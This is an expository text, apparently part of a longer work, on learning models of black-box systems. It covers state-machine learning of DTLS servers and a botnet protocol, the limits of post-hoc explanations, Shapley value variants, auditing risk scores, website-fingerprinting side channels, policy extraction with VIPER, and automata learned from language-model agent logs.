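The distribution can also make some behaviour practically unreachable. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2022) generates random sequences by flipping a biased coin before each new symbol to decide whether to stop. If the chance of stopping is 10%, only about 12% of tests contain 20 inputs or more, and a fault that takes 200 inputs to appear will almost certainly never come up. The tests also leave out any input outside the chosen alphabet. If the failure counter also cleared after an hour's wait, no quick sequence of connect, fail and close would reveal it.

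*Conformance testing* replaces random sequences with systematic ones. A classic version, the W-method, brings the system to each state of the hypothesis, sends every short sequence of inputs from there, and then checks which state the system has reached. If the login server has at most seven states, about 400 tests are enough to show whether the five-state hypothesis is correct. That is fewer than 508, with no chance of missing an error. However, the number of tests roughly triples with each additional state the analyst allows for, and the analyst cannot verify the maximum number of states from replies alone.

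### Thirteen DTLS implementations

*Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing* (Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2020), the study of encryption servers mentioned at the beginning, used this approach on thirteen implementations from ten vendors. It used TTT, a more efficient descendant of L\*, with a refinement of the W-method to look for counterexamples.

L\* works with a small set of abstract symbols, while a DTLS server requires encrypted messages with correct keys and sequence numbers. A program called a *mapper* translates between the two. It does the same job as trace abstraction does for a log and affects the result just as much. The model of TinyDTLS, an implementation for small devices, had 36 states with one way of tracking the messages exchanged so far and 22 with another. The learned machine therefore describes the server's behavior as translated by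 a particular mapper. This mapper never reordered or split messages, so the models don't show how the servers handle such messages.

The algorithm also assumes that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but real servers sometimes reply late, which can be mistaken for no reply. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues adjusted the waiting times for each server and checked every counterexample before accepting it. When a sequence produced conflicting replies, they repeated it until at least 80% of the replies agreed.

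The table shows some of the runs in which client certificates were optional. The input alphabets differ, so the sizes are only roughly comparable.

| Implementation | States | Total tests | Tests before the final hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| MbedTLS | 20 | 34,236 | 3,108 |
| OpenSSL | 22 | 49,467 | 9,003 |
| GnuTLS 3.6.7 | 19 | 84,896 | 39,513 |
| PionDTLS | 66 | 113,508 | 68,792 |
| Scandium, original | 45 | 45,087 | 7,006 |
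| Scandium, repaired | 17 | 27,352 | 2,033 |

For OpenSSL, the learner reached its final hypothesis after about 9,000 tests, and another 40,000 did not refute it. GnuTLS needed far more tests than its size suggests because it sends no response to most unexpected messages, which makes its states hard to tell apart from outside.

The study found four serious security vulnerabilities, as well as several functional bugs and departures from the standard. Three implementations did not properly check message order. The worst case was JSSE, Java's default library, where a client could pass authentication without proving that it held the private key for its certificate. The same flaw affected JSSE's implementation of TLS, the more widely used protocol on which DTLS is based. Oracle fixed it in January 2020.

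The algorithm never finished learning JSSE, and Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues found the flaw in a model that was still incomplete after two days. An incomplete model can be enough to find a flaw, because researchers can check a suspicious sequence in the model by running that sequence on the server. But the model would have been a poor basis for claiming that JSSE had no other flaws. Even for the servers where learning finished, they say that passing the tests is not an absolute guarantee.

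Finding the faults also took a good deal of work after the models were learned. Fiterău-Broştean and colleagues looked for sequences that completed a connection while skipping, repeating or reordering messages. For the 66-state PionDTLS model, they first removed every state from which a connection could no longer be completed, which left 11 states. They found one bug in PionDTLS from the model, and only when they investigated it did they find a more serious one, which was that the server accepted unencrypted data.

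They report that the most serious bugs were in the implementations with the largest models, and suggest improving software by reducing the number of states. That fits Scandium, whose model shrank after the developers added proper checks on message order. But size is an unreliable sign of bugs. One variant of TinyDTLS had fewer states than the other because it crashed on certain inputs, and the login server has two fewer states than its specification because of the fault.

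Later work has extended the method without changing it. *DTLS-Fuzzer* (Fiterău-Broştean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that learns models of DTLS clients as well as servers. A follow-up thesis, *An Extended Analysis of DTLS Implementations Using Protocol State Fuzzing*, examined OpenSSL, MbedTLS, LibreSSL and WolfSSL. It reports several departures from the standard, no major security flaws, and state machines large enough to require automated analysis.

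### A botnet's control protocol

Sometimes the running system belongs to an opponent. *Inference and Analysis of Formal Models of Botnet Command and Control Protocols* (Cho, Babić and colleagues, 2010) studied MegaD, a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) that take orders from central servers. The protocol had no published specification, and every query went over the internet to a server that might be slow to reply.

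The number of queries was therefore the main obstacle. Cho and colleagues adapted a version of L\* for Mealy machines so that it stored earlier replies and predicted others instead of asking for them. This cut both the queries and the time by about a factor of ten, with the time falling from days to hours. To check the method, they also learned the state machine of Postfix, a mail server, and compared it with the published standard for sending email.

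The resulting model of MegaD helped the researchers identify weak links and design flaws in the protocol. They also inferred that the botnet's servers were communicating with each other through channels that an outsider could not observe. The study covered only one botnet protocol and one mail server, so it is better evidence that the approach can work than of how often it does. The approach also depends on the server continuing to respond normally, and an operator who notices the queries can disconnect the server or change its replies.

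### The same algorithm on a neural network

The system being queried can be a trained neural network instead of a server. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav queried recurrent networks in a 2018 conference paper, and later work applied the approach to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models.

A network is easier to query than a server in several ways. It starts each sequence from the same internal state, so resetting it takes no extra work, and a typical classifier gives the same answer every time. Hundreds of tests may take less than a second. Someone with access to the network's activations can also do better than random testing. When a hypothesis disagreed with the simplified network that Weiss and colleagues had built, they could run the full network to see which was wrong.

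Stopping may be harder, though. A recurrent network's internal state consists of real numbers, and its behaviour need not match any small state machine, so L\* can keep finding counterexamples and adding states indefinitely. The 2023 version of *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* caps the number of rounds and uses the last hypothesis as an approximation.

The procedure is otherwise unchanged, so it is a good test of where to draw the line between surrogates and reverse engineering from traces. Suppose a recurrent network imitates the login server perfectly. L\* sends both the same queries, gets the same replies and produces the same five-state diagram for each. Only the target differs, so the network's diagram is a surrogate and the server's is not. Anyone who keeps such a diagram should record which black box answered the queries, because the diagram won't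 show it and a repair to the server would make only the server's diagram obsolete.

### Language models that choose their own queries

L\* follows a fixed rule for choosing its queries. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested whether a language model could work out a black box from observations alone, and whether it did better when it could choose queries itself. They used three kinds of black box:

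- short programs that turn a list of numbers into a single number
- 46 formal languages, such as "some number of As followed by the same number of Bs"
- an equation from economics that determines which of two baskets of goods is worth more

For the formal languages, the model could test whether a string was allowed, which is a membership query. L\* could never finish on the language of As and Bs, because no finite state machine can count an unlimited number of As.

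The main experiments used GPT-4o. In the observation condition, it received 2 to 100 random examples and then had to describe the rule. In the query condition, it started with 10 examples and could try its own inputs for 5 to 50 rounds. A second version of GPT-4o scored the descriptions of programs and languages from 0 to 10 against the true rule. For the equation, the score measured how close the estimated numbers were to the true ones.

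When given only observations, GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10 examples. Bayesian algorithms designed for each task kept improving, although GPT-4o did better at first on programs and languages. When it could choose its own queries, GPT-4o improved steadily on all three tasks.

Geng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o gained from choosing its own queries because those queries were more informative than random ones. They gave the examples that GPT-4o had collected to a fresh run of GPT-4o as plain observations, and it did worse than the run that had chosen them. The Bayesian algorithms did not generally benefit from these examples either. Geng and colleagues conclude that much of the gain came from forming and testing hypotheses. That seems plausible, but the fresh run also lacked the written analysis that went with the queries, so part of the gain may have come from the extra reasoning.

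They also had people classify 20 very poor answers from the observation condition for each task. With programs, 17 of the 20 were needlessly complicated. With the equation, 16 overlooked information that was in the examples. With the formal languages, 8 were needlessly complicated, 11 overlooked information, and one fitted neither description.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence of what a current model could do. The comparison with L\* would be limited even with a newer model. L\* returns a machine that anyone can run against the black box, whereas most of these scores came from a language model that was given the true rule and used it to grade another model's prose description. Nobody has the true rule for a real server, so the analyst would have to turn the description into predictions and test them on the server.

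## Explaining a predictor trained on a system's traces

Learning a state machine requires a small alphabet of events, which some traces don't obviously have. The cache activity of a processor while a web page loads is a long series of numbers, and nobody knows beforehand which stretches matter. For such cases, Nadeem and colleagues describe a second form of reverse engineering. The analyst trains an opaque predictor on the traces, applies a post-hoc explainer to the predictor, and treats the explanation as information about the traces. In one of their examples, Iadarola and colleagues combined saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a prediction, into one heatmap per malware family to show how the families' code differed.

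The predictor is explained in order to understand the system, and this can fail in two ways. The explanation may misdescribe the predictor, or it may correctly describe a predictor that relies on something irrelevant to how the system works.

### Which web requests leak information

The browser study mentioned at the beginning is a good example of the method. *XAI-Based Microarchitectural Side-Channel Analysis for Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (Gülmezoglu, 2022) investigates what reveals a person's browsing to other software on the same computer. Earlier work had shown that predictors could identify websites from side-channel signals, but had not closely examined which parts of the signals gave the sites away. Defenders need to know that to decide what to hide.

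According to Iowa State University's summary of the study, the data came from Google Chrome and Tor Browser and consisted of performance counters, which count events inside the processor, and cache occupancy, which indicates how much of the shared cache other programs are using. Gülmezoglu trained several machine-learning and deep-learning models to recognise websites from these signals, then applied LIME and saliency maps to find the most revealing points in each recording.

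A revealing point is only a position in a series of measurements, so it is of little use to a browser developer. Gülmezoglu therefore collected a second data set with the developer tools of Chrome and Firefox and matched the revealing points to network activity, which made it possible to identify the web requests that leaked the most information. Gülmezoglu also scored the explainers with standard metrics and proposed a defence that uses the explanations to obscure the signal.

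The matching is reasonable evidence that certain requests coincide with leaks, but a browser does many things while it handles a request. In *Fish and Chips*, Feng, O'Connel and colleagues consider the method effective at linking a user's activity to leakage, but say it gives no insight into how the information reaches the attacker. The link might be enough for a website's developer, since it shows which requests to change, but the designer of a processor or operating system needs to know how the information gets out.

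### The chain of approximation

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this gap is a general one. They write the method as a chain

f ← h\* ← g\*

where f is the real phenomenon, h\* is a predictor that approximates it, and g\* is an explanation that approximates the predictor. The first link is *reliable* if the predictor gets the outcomes right. The second is *faithful* if the explanation correctly describes what the predictor computes. Scientists usually want a further claim, about the causal, mechanistic or counterfactual structure of f. Oh and Jin argue that improving the two links can never establish such a claim, because neither check takes the phenomenon's structure as an input. They develop the argument through three cases.

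DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on laterality markers, the labels that distinguish left from right on an X-ray. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size, which confirmed what the maps showed. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers indicated which source an image came from. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps didn't distinguish markers from signs of disease, so the researchers needed knowledge of radiology to do so.

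Testing at new hospitals exposed that mistake, but it can't expose every mistake of this kind. In the second case, how patients were positioned for the X-ray had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both of the study's data sets. If this held in every population that anyone could test, a predictor that used positioning would make the same predictions as one that used signs of disease, however many patients the researchers added. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two, but by assumption there are none to find. Researchers would have to create one by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, and either requires already knowing something about the phenomenon.

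The third case assumes a perfect predictor, which agrees with the phenomenon on every input and uses no spurious features. Two such predictors could still work differently inside, with only one working the way the phenomenon does, and both could have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist who happened to have that one would believe something true about the phenomenon, but only by luck, because her evidence would have been the same if she had the other.

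One response to this problem is to allow only predictors whose structure matches the phenomenon's known causes. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but the structural knowledge then comes from whoever imposed the constraint. The constraint also leaves the details of each step open, and the same problem applies to those details.

They conclude only that the chain can suggest how the phenomenon *might* work, not how it actually works. Even to count as a serious hypothesis, an explanation has to fit existing theory, agree with evidence from systems whose structure is known, or be testable against the phenomenon.

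The best reply comes from *reliabilism*, the view that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it. Oh and Jin cite Juan Durán for this position. It implies that a predictor's record of being right is enough to justify some claims, whether or not the predictor works like its target. Oh and Jin agree when the claim is only that a prediction is approximately correct, but not when the claim is about a mechanism.

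The reply seems stronger for a server than for an X-ray. A server's inputs are actions a client can take, so a predictor that was right about every sequence of them would also be right about what would happen if a client reconnected after two failures. The login server's owner needs little more than that counterfactual to decide whether the lockout works. An X-ray is an effect of the disease, so editing the image doesn't change the patient and shows only how the predictor responds.

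Even a perfect predictor of the login server would not show how the server works internally. The server might keep the failure count with the connection and lose it on disconnecting, or keep it with the account and wrongly clear it. A programmer who has to repair the fault needs to know which. The five-state machine from L\* doesn't settle this either, so the limit applies to behavioural evidence in general. No log can show that a predictor is right about every sequence, which is a more serious problem in practice.

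### Two features that always agree

The login log from the ordinary week contains a small version of the positioning problem. Suppose the owner trains a predictor on the 100 traces to say, before each event, whether that event will be a lock. Among its features are two yes-or-no questions:

- Has the client failed at least three times *in this connection*?
- Has the client failed at least three times *on this account* since the last successful login?

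The two features always give the same answer in this log. Two traces each contain three failures, all in one connection, and nobody else fails more than twice, so a predictor can use either feature and get every lock right. Only the first feature matters on the actual server, but under the specification the second should matter. The owner wants to know about this discrepancy, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't reveal it.

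The two ways of calculating Shapley values treat such features differently. Both average the change in a value v(S) as features join the set S of known features in every possible order. Chen and colleagues compare these definitions:

- *interventional*: v(S) = E[f(x) | do(S)]
- *observational*: v(S) = E[f(x) | S]

Here f is the predictor, and E is an average over the features not in S. The interventional version sets the features in S to their known values and lets the others vary as if they were unrelated to those in S. The observational version averages only over cases consistent with the known values, so knowing one feature can give information about another.

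Suppose the predictor uses only the connection feature, returning 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. The log has 319 events and two locks, so the average output is 2/319, or about 0.006. Just before a lock the output is 1, which is 0.994 above the average, and this difference is divided between the features. The interventional method assigns all of it to the connection feature, because setting the account feature doesn't change the output. With the observational method, knowing either feature's value reveals the other's and raises the expected output to 1. The feature added first therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature half.

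| Method and predictor | Connection feature | Account feature |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, predictor uses connection feature | 0.994 | 0 |
| Interventional, predictor uses account feature | 0 | 0.994 |
| Observational, either predictor | 0.497 | 0.497 |

Chen and colleagues call interventional values "true to the model" and observational values "true to the data". The interventional values show which feature the predictor uses, so they change if it uses the other feature instead. The observational values stay the same because the data support both features equally. Neither method can show the owner which feature the server uses, but the even split in the observational values at least shows that there are two candidates.

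Each method also has a drawback. Computing interventional values can require impossible inputs, such as a client with three failures in a connection but fewer than three on the account. Observational values can credit features that the predictor never receives. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health survey data to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The observational method still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist circumference. That credit would be misleading in a description of the model, but it can help reveal indirect dependence on a deliberately excluded sensitive feature.

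Their two main experiments show when each method is preferable. In the first, a model predicted whether borrowers would default, and hypothetical applicants reduced their predicted risk by setting their highest-ranked features to the average. The risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This is close to guaranteed for a linear model, since the top-ranked features are those whose change most affects the output. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) also criticises the model-centred approach for taking the model out of its context of use, which makes its impact on real populations harder to assess. An applicant who follows such a ranking may lower their predicted risk without becoming any more likely to repay the loan.

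The second experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of these genes, trained a sparse linear model (Lasso), and counted how many of the 40 each ranking recovered. Both rankings recovered more than a random one, and the observational ranking recovered the most. A sparse model tends to select one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The observational method spreads credit across the group, so a causal gene that the model omitted can still rank highly.

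Elastic Net, a different model that itself spreads weight across correlated genes, gave similar results with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours. The choice of predictor can therefore matter as much as the choice of explainer. Chen and colleagues could count correct answers only because they had chosen the causal genes themselves. With a real drug, a high-ranking gene would be a candidate for laboratory tests.

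Researchers still use both methods, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) compares them on US census data. Researchers don't always say which target they have in mind. In *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts*, Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde (2022) reviewed nine papers on explaining neural networks and found it unclear whether the papers' goal was to understand the model or to give people explanations they could act on where the model is used.

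### Comparing scores with outcomes

One way to keep the two targets apart is to build a readable model of each. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *Distill-and-Compare* for risk scores from proprietary predictors that an auditor can't query. The auditor has only records with the scores, the true outcomes and some of the features.

Tan and colleagues fit a *mimic model* to the scores, which makes it a surrogate, and an *outcome model* to what actually happened. Both use the same records and the same additive form:

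g(prediction) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + … + terms for pairs of features

Here g is a fixed function that puts the prediction on a suitable scale. Each h is a curve that shows how much one feature adds to the predicted risk, so the auditor can subtract one model's curve from the other's. Two decision trees would be much harder to compare. If a score is not in line with the outcomes, Tan and colleagues rescale it before fitting. They also calculate confidence intervals to separate real differences from noise.

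The first tests of the method used scores whose workings were at least partly known. One score, a simple formula for weapon possession in New York police stops, gives three features the weights 3, 1 and 1. The mimic model recovered these weights and gave the other features zero. For a Chicago police score, the department had published 16 features and said that the score used only eight. The mimic model's curves were flat for the eight unused features, which included race and sex. The outcome model's curves for those features were not flat, so the features contained information about who would be involved in a shooting, even though the score did not use them.

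COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending, was a harder case. The two models agreed closely on the effect of previous offences, but the mimic model assigned higher risk to African American defendants and to women, and lower risk to white defendants and to men, than the outcome model did. It also predicted low risk at ages 18 and 19, where the outcome model predicted the highest risk.

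Tan and colleagues list several possible reasons for such differences. Some groups are small. For example, people aged 18 to 20 make up only 3% of the records. COMPAS may handle combinations of features poorly, or its designers may have kept it simple for unusual ages. It may also use features that the auditor doesn't have. The outcomes may reflect past discrimination, so the outcome model is not a neutral standard.

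"Distill-and-Compare" tests for missing features by comparing the errors of a mimic model, trained to predict the score, with those of an outcome model, trained to predict what actually happened. If the score uses a feature that helps predict outcomes but is missing from the records, both models should tend to make their larger errors on the same people. The correlation between the errors was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores tested. No mimic model got its typical error (the root mean squared error) clearly below 2 points on COMPAS's ten-point scale, and 3,000 extra records barely helped. Missing features therefore seem a more likely problem than too little data.

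This weakens the COMPAS findings considerably. The mimic model may give weight to race because it lacks a feature that correlates with race, so that weight doesn't show that COMPAS uses race directly. The differences are still worth asking the vendor about.

The method would also be useful for the login detector. Of the 170 night-time sessions with fewer than three failures, the detector flagged four, and twelve came from the patient attacker. If the security team had labelled those twelve as attacks, the outcome model would give the group a risk of at least 7% and the mimic model about 2%. The difference would point to the detector's blind spot but would not show how the server's counter works.

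### Retraining, removing and intervening

The easiest check on an explanation is to retrain the predictor with different random seeds and different kinds of model. If accuracy stays the same while the top feature changes, the data fit more than one explanation, and the analyst should report them all. If the top feature stays the same, that is weaker evidence for a single explanation, because many tree learners break ties by taking the first feature in the list. A hundred retrained trees could all split on the account feature simply because it comes first.

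Removing a feature and retraining shows whether the predictor can be as accurate without it. Without the connection feature, the login predictor would use the account feature and still predict every lock correctly. This reveals the duplicate, but an analyst who removed only the connection feature might conclude that failures per connection are unimportant. Removing both features together would show that the predictor needs at least one of them to stay accurate, unless other features carry the same information.

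To find out which feature the server uses, someone has to test the server on a case where the two would give different results. The patient attacker's trace records such a case, with three failures on the account but only one in the current connection. The server didn't lock, which rules out the account feature.

In *There's Always a Bigger Fish*, Cook, Drean and colleagues re-examined a website-identification attack by Shusterman and colleagues. The attack repeatedly timed accesses to a large block of memory, and its developers attributed its success to the processor's cache. Cook and colleagues removed the memory accesses and retrained the predictor. It identified one of 100 websites with 96.6% accuracy on both Chrome and Safari, compared with 91.4% on Chrome and 72.6% on Safari in the original study. The original figures came from older browsers and different processors, so the comparison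 is inexact, but the attack clearly didn't need the memory accesses.

They then changed parts of the system one at a time. Fixing the processor speed and keeping the two programs on separate cores barely affected accuracy. Moving some interrupts (signals that make a processor pause its current program) to other cores reduced accuracy from 94.0% to 88.2%. They also recorded interrupts inside the operating system and found that these caused over 99% of the pauses longer than 100 nanoseconds. They concluded that both versions of the attack relied mainly on interrupts.

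Feng and colleagues later found that this was only part of the answer. They identified four sources of leakage: interrupts, changes in processor speed, competition for the same core, and the cache. On some machines they could control all four and eliminate the leak in the version without memory accesses. When they turned the sources back on one at a time, each alone was enough to identify websites. The cache contributed even in this version, because the victim's activity could push the attacking program's instructions out of it. In the original version, the timings correlated most strongly with cache events, which partly supports the explanation that Cook and colleagues had rejected.

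Removing one source from a running system can therefore mislead in the same way as removing one of two duplicate features, because another source may carry the same information. Researchers can avoid this by turning every source off and restoring one at a time, but only if they can control them all. Feng and colleagues could not fully do this for the original attack, and they suspect that competition for main memory accounts for the rest. Partitioning the cache, a commonly proposed defense, would leave the other sources available to attackers.

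## Modelling an AI agent from its policy or from its logs

An AI agent chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. An analyst can query the predictor inside the agent to build a surrogate model, or collect the agent's traces and reverse engineer a model from them. With both kinds of model available, it is easy to lose track of what a particular one describes.

Suppose the security team passes the login detector's alerts to an agent built on a language model. The agent can read the server's log, block an account or close the alert, and its prompt tells it to investigate before acting. A readable model could have any of three targets:

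- *The language model.* Given the text so far, which step does it choose next? An analyst can send it the same text a hundred times and count the answers.
- *The agent*, meaning the language model together with its prompt, its tools and the software that connects them. Removing the blocking tool changes the agent but not the language model.
- *The agent in its environment.* The agent's log also depends on which alerts arrive and what the server has recorded. If attackers lose interest for a month, blocked accounts disappear from the agent's log even though nobody has changed the agent.

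Programs that play games or control machines are simpler, since they usually have no prompt or tools. Researchers extracted readable models from these first.

### Extracting a tree from a control policy

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The result is a *policy*, a function from the state of the environment to an action. One could fit a surrogate tree to it in the usual way, by recording the states the policy visits and the actions it takes there. But when the tree makes a mistake, it may reach a state the policy never visited, for which the training data contain no example.

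An algorithm called DAgger solves this by letting the tree act. It runs the tree, labels every state the tree reaches with the original policy's action, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, found that DAgger's trees were much larger than necessary, because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Their algorithm, VIPER, gives each state s the weight

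V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the original policy. V(s) is the expected total reward from following the policy from state s onward. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in that state. In the video game Pong, it should be small while the ball is moving away and large just before the ball reaches the paddle.

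VIPER runs the same rounds as DAgger but fits each new tree to a sample in which high-weight states appear more often. After the last round, it keeps the tree that performed best in validation.

One example in the paper shows why the weights matter. It amounts to a corridor with the agent in the middle. The best policy walks left and takes a side door just before the end, for a reward of, say, 300. A policy that always walks left misses the door and earns nothing, while one that always walks right reaches the other end and earns 299.5. The always-left policy still scores much higher on fidelity, because it differs from the best policy in only one place, whereas the always-right policy agrees with the best policy in only one place.

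On Pong, VIPER extracted a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the original network did. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. VIPER's tree used seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed, instead of the screen image. On a harder task, making a simulated two-legged cheetah run, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees because a logic solver can check them. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, the network and a 31-node tree both got the maximum score in tests. But the solver found a case where the ball started near the edge of the screen, and the tree moved the paddle back and forth and missed the ball. The network did not have this fault. After Bastani and colleagues added one node to the tree, the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof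 covers only the tree, and the researchers point out that the network may have other faults that nobody has found.

### Building a readable agent or interpreting an opaque one

Bewley argues that researchers in this area often fail to decide whether they are building a readable agent or interpreting an opaque one. This is a more complicated form of Zhou's fidelity-accuracy dilemma. An agent's actions have no true labels, so the nearest equivalent of accuracy is the reward the readable policy earns when run on its own. Someone who wants to replace the opaque agent should measure this reward and ignore fidelity.

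Someone who wants to understand the opaque agent should measure the tree's fidelity to it, and must choose which states to measure it on. The default is the states the opaque agent visits. The tree will usually visit different states when it acts, because their trajectories diverge after they first choose different actions. An analyst with a specific question might use only the states relevant to it, such as the moments before a crash. The tree's fidelity can differ across these sets of states.

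In one of Bewley's earlier experiments with driving policies, the largest trees matched the original policy on over 99.9% of unseen test examples, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In another team's study of a Mario game, a tree trained for fidelity received about 30% less reward than the original policy, and doubling its size did not help. Two policies can also receive the same reward in entirely different ways, so equal reward would not prove fidelity.

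Bewley also criticises the VIPER paper for analysing the tree to prove properties of the original network. That seems unfair, since Bastani and colleagues present their proofs as proofs about the tree. In a later experiment they wanted a guarantee that a controller would balance a pole stably. Neither the network nor its tree was stable, so they trained a new tree on a different controller that was stable. Changing the controller that the tree copies makes sense only if the goal is to build a readable agent. Still, anyone who used the first Pong tree to interpret the network would have reported a fault that the network did not have, which is the kind of error Bewley warns about.

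Later work falls on both sides of the distinction. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) describes a problem for builders, which is that a small tree can perform poorly if it uses its few nodes to imitate a complicated policy. Searching directly for a small tree with high reward works significantly better than VIPER at those sizes. By contrast, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to fit a tree as a surrogate and extracts a description of the agent's behaviour from it, so fidelity is the right measure there.

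The size of the tree is a problem for both purposes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a reader can always trace the rules behind a single action in a VIPER tree, but that nobody could work through a deep tree by hand. *MAVIPER* (2022) and *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) extend the approach to several agents acting together, such as traffic-light controllers at neighbouring junctions.

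VIPER is now mainly a baseline. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a successor with higher fidelity and reward. Recent comparisons do not always use VIPER in its original form. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), the original policy provides no Q values, so the version of VIPER tested there weights states by the gap between the scores of the top two actions.

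*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that VIPER works only when a few numbers can describe the state. For a language-model agent, the state is a transcript that may run to thousands of words. Most attempts to model such agents therefore start from their logs.

### One state per activity

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026; not the team that studied the MegaD botnet) learn state machines from the logs of language-model agents. They first turn each message in a log into an activity, such as the name of the tool the agent called, and arrange the activity sequences in a prefix tree. Then they merge all states reached by the same activity. In a trace that goes search, edit, search, run, both searches lead to one "search" state, which creates a loop between searching and editing. Finally, they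 delete any transition that occurred only once in the log, unless it is the only way out of a state.

The merging rule needs no statistical test. It always gives one state per activity plus a start state, and the transitions record which activities directly followed which. Process-mining researchers have long used this structure, which they call a "directly-follows graph".

Applied to the login log, which has five kinds of event, this rule produces a machine with six states. The machine reproduces all 100 traces, including the patient attacker's, which the seven-state machine from ALERGIA could not reproduce. But every failed login leads to the same state, from which the machine allows a lock, another failure, a successful login or a disconnection. It therefore permits a lock after one failure, or a hundred failures without a lock. The machine no longer enforces the lockout rule, although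 its precision on the log falls only from 95% to 86%.

For agents, the loss depends on how much earlier steps influence the next one. Cho and colleagues measured the uncertainty about the next activity of SWE-agent, a coding agent, as 2.16 bits with no context, 1.06 bits given the last activity and 0.80 bits given the last two. Most of the reduction comes from the last activity, but the one before it adds some information that the machine cannot represent.

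They tested the method on twelve public datasets, using 80% of each to build the machine and the rest to test it. The machines had between 7 and 43 states, and replay fitness was at least 0.997 on all twelve. Here fitness is an average over traces instead of events. Nine datasets had usable records of which runs succeeded:

| Dataset | Kind of task | Traces | States | Failure prediction (AUROC) |
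|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 43 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | Using websites | 8,337 | 25 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Safety test | 1,000 | 15 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Using a desktop | 5,000 | 25 | 0.890 |
| tau2-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 18 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 25 | 0.799 |
| tau2-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 19 | 0.779 |
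| OSWorld | Using a desktop | 2,166 | 27 | 0.774 |
| SWE-smith | Coding, synthetic | 500 | 10 | 0.703 |

Cho and colleagues also tested what the machines exclude by replaying random sequences and shuffled traces. The machines rejected all of the random sequences and at least 99.9% of the shuffled traces. This test is fairly easy because one forbidden step is enough for rejection. The SWE-agent machine allows only 51 of about 600 possible transitions, so even a ten-step random sequence will almost certainly include a forbidden one. Deleting one event from a real trace is a harder test, and on the telecom data the machine rejected only 61% of the traces altered this way.

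### Predicting which runs will fail

AUROC, in the last column, is the same measure as the AUC in the Kubernetes study, here used to compare failed and successful runs. On the telecom data, a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run about 94% of the time. AUROC does not measure how many alarms would be false at a given threshold.

Fitness, meaning whether a run replays on the machine, barely predicts failure on its own, with an AUROC of about 0.5. The scores come from a separate classifier, whose inputs include how often a run visits each state, how long the messages are there, how often errors occur, and how improbable the run's transitions are. The machine mainly organises this information by state.

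It is not clear how much that organisation adds. On the SWE-agent data, a simpler classifier that used only the sequence of activities reached 0.793, and one with the per-state information reached 0.813. Even this small gain may come from the message lengths and error rates, which the sequence classifier did not have.

Cho and colleagues also built a monitor that could stop failing runs early. On SWE-agent, it had an F₁ score of 0.904 after seeing an average of 32% of a run. But they acknowledge that a monitor that flagged every run would score 0.914, because 84.3% of these runs fail.

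The machines were more clearly useful for predicting the next step. GPT-4.1-mini predicted the next activity better when given the machine's transition probabilities and common continuations than when given a list of typical successful workflows. The gains ranged from 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points across all eight datasets tested. Cho and colleagues chose the prompt format using one of the eight, the retail data, so the result there is probably slightly inflated.

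### How many traces are enough?

The paper gives a bound on the number of traces needed to find every transition. Suppose there are r transitions and each appears in at least a share p of all traces. The probability that N independent traces all miss a particular transition is at most (1 − p)^N, which is less than e^(−pN). The probability that they miss at least one of the r transitions is then at most r · e^(−pN). To keep this below δ, the analyst needs

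N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

With the 51 transitions of SWE-agent, a minimum frequency of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, this gives

100 × ln(51/0.05) = 100 × 6.93 = 693

so 693 traces should be enough. Real traces are not fully independent, and Cho and colleagues estimate that this raises the requirement by about 11% on average.

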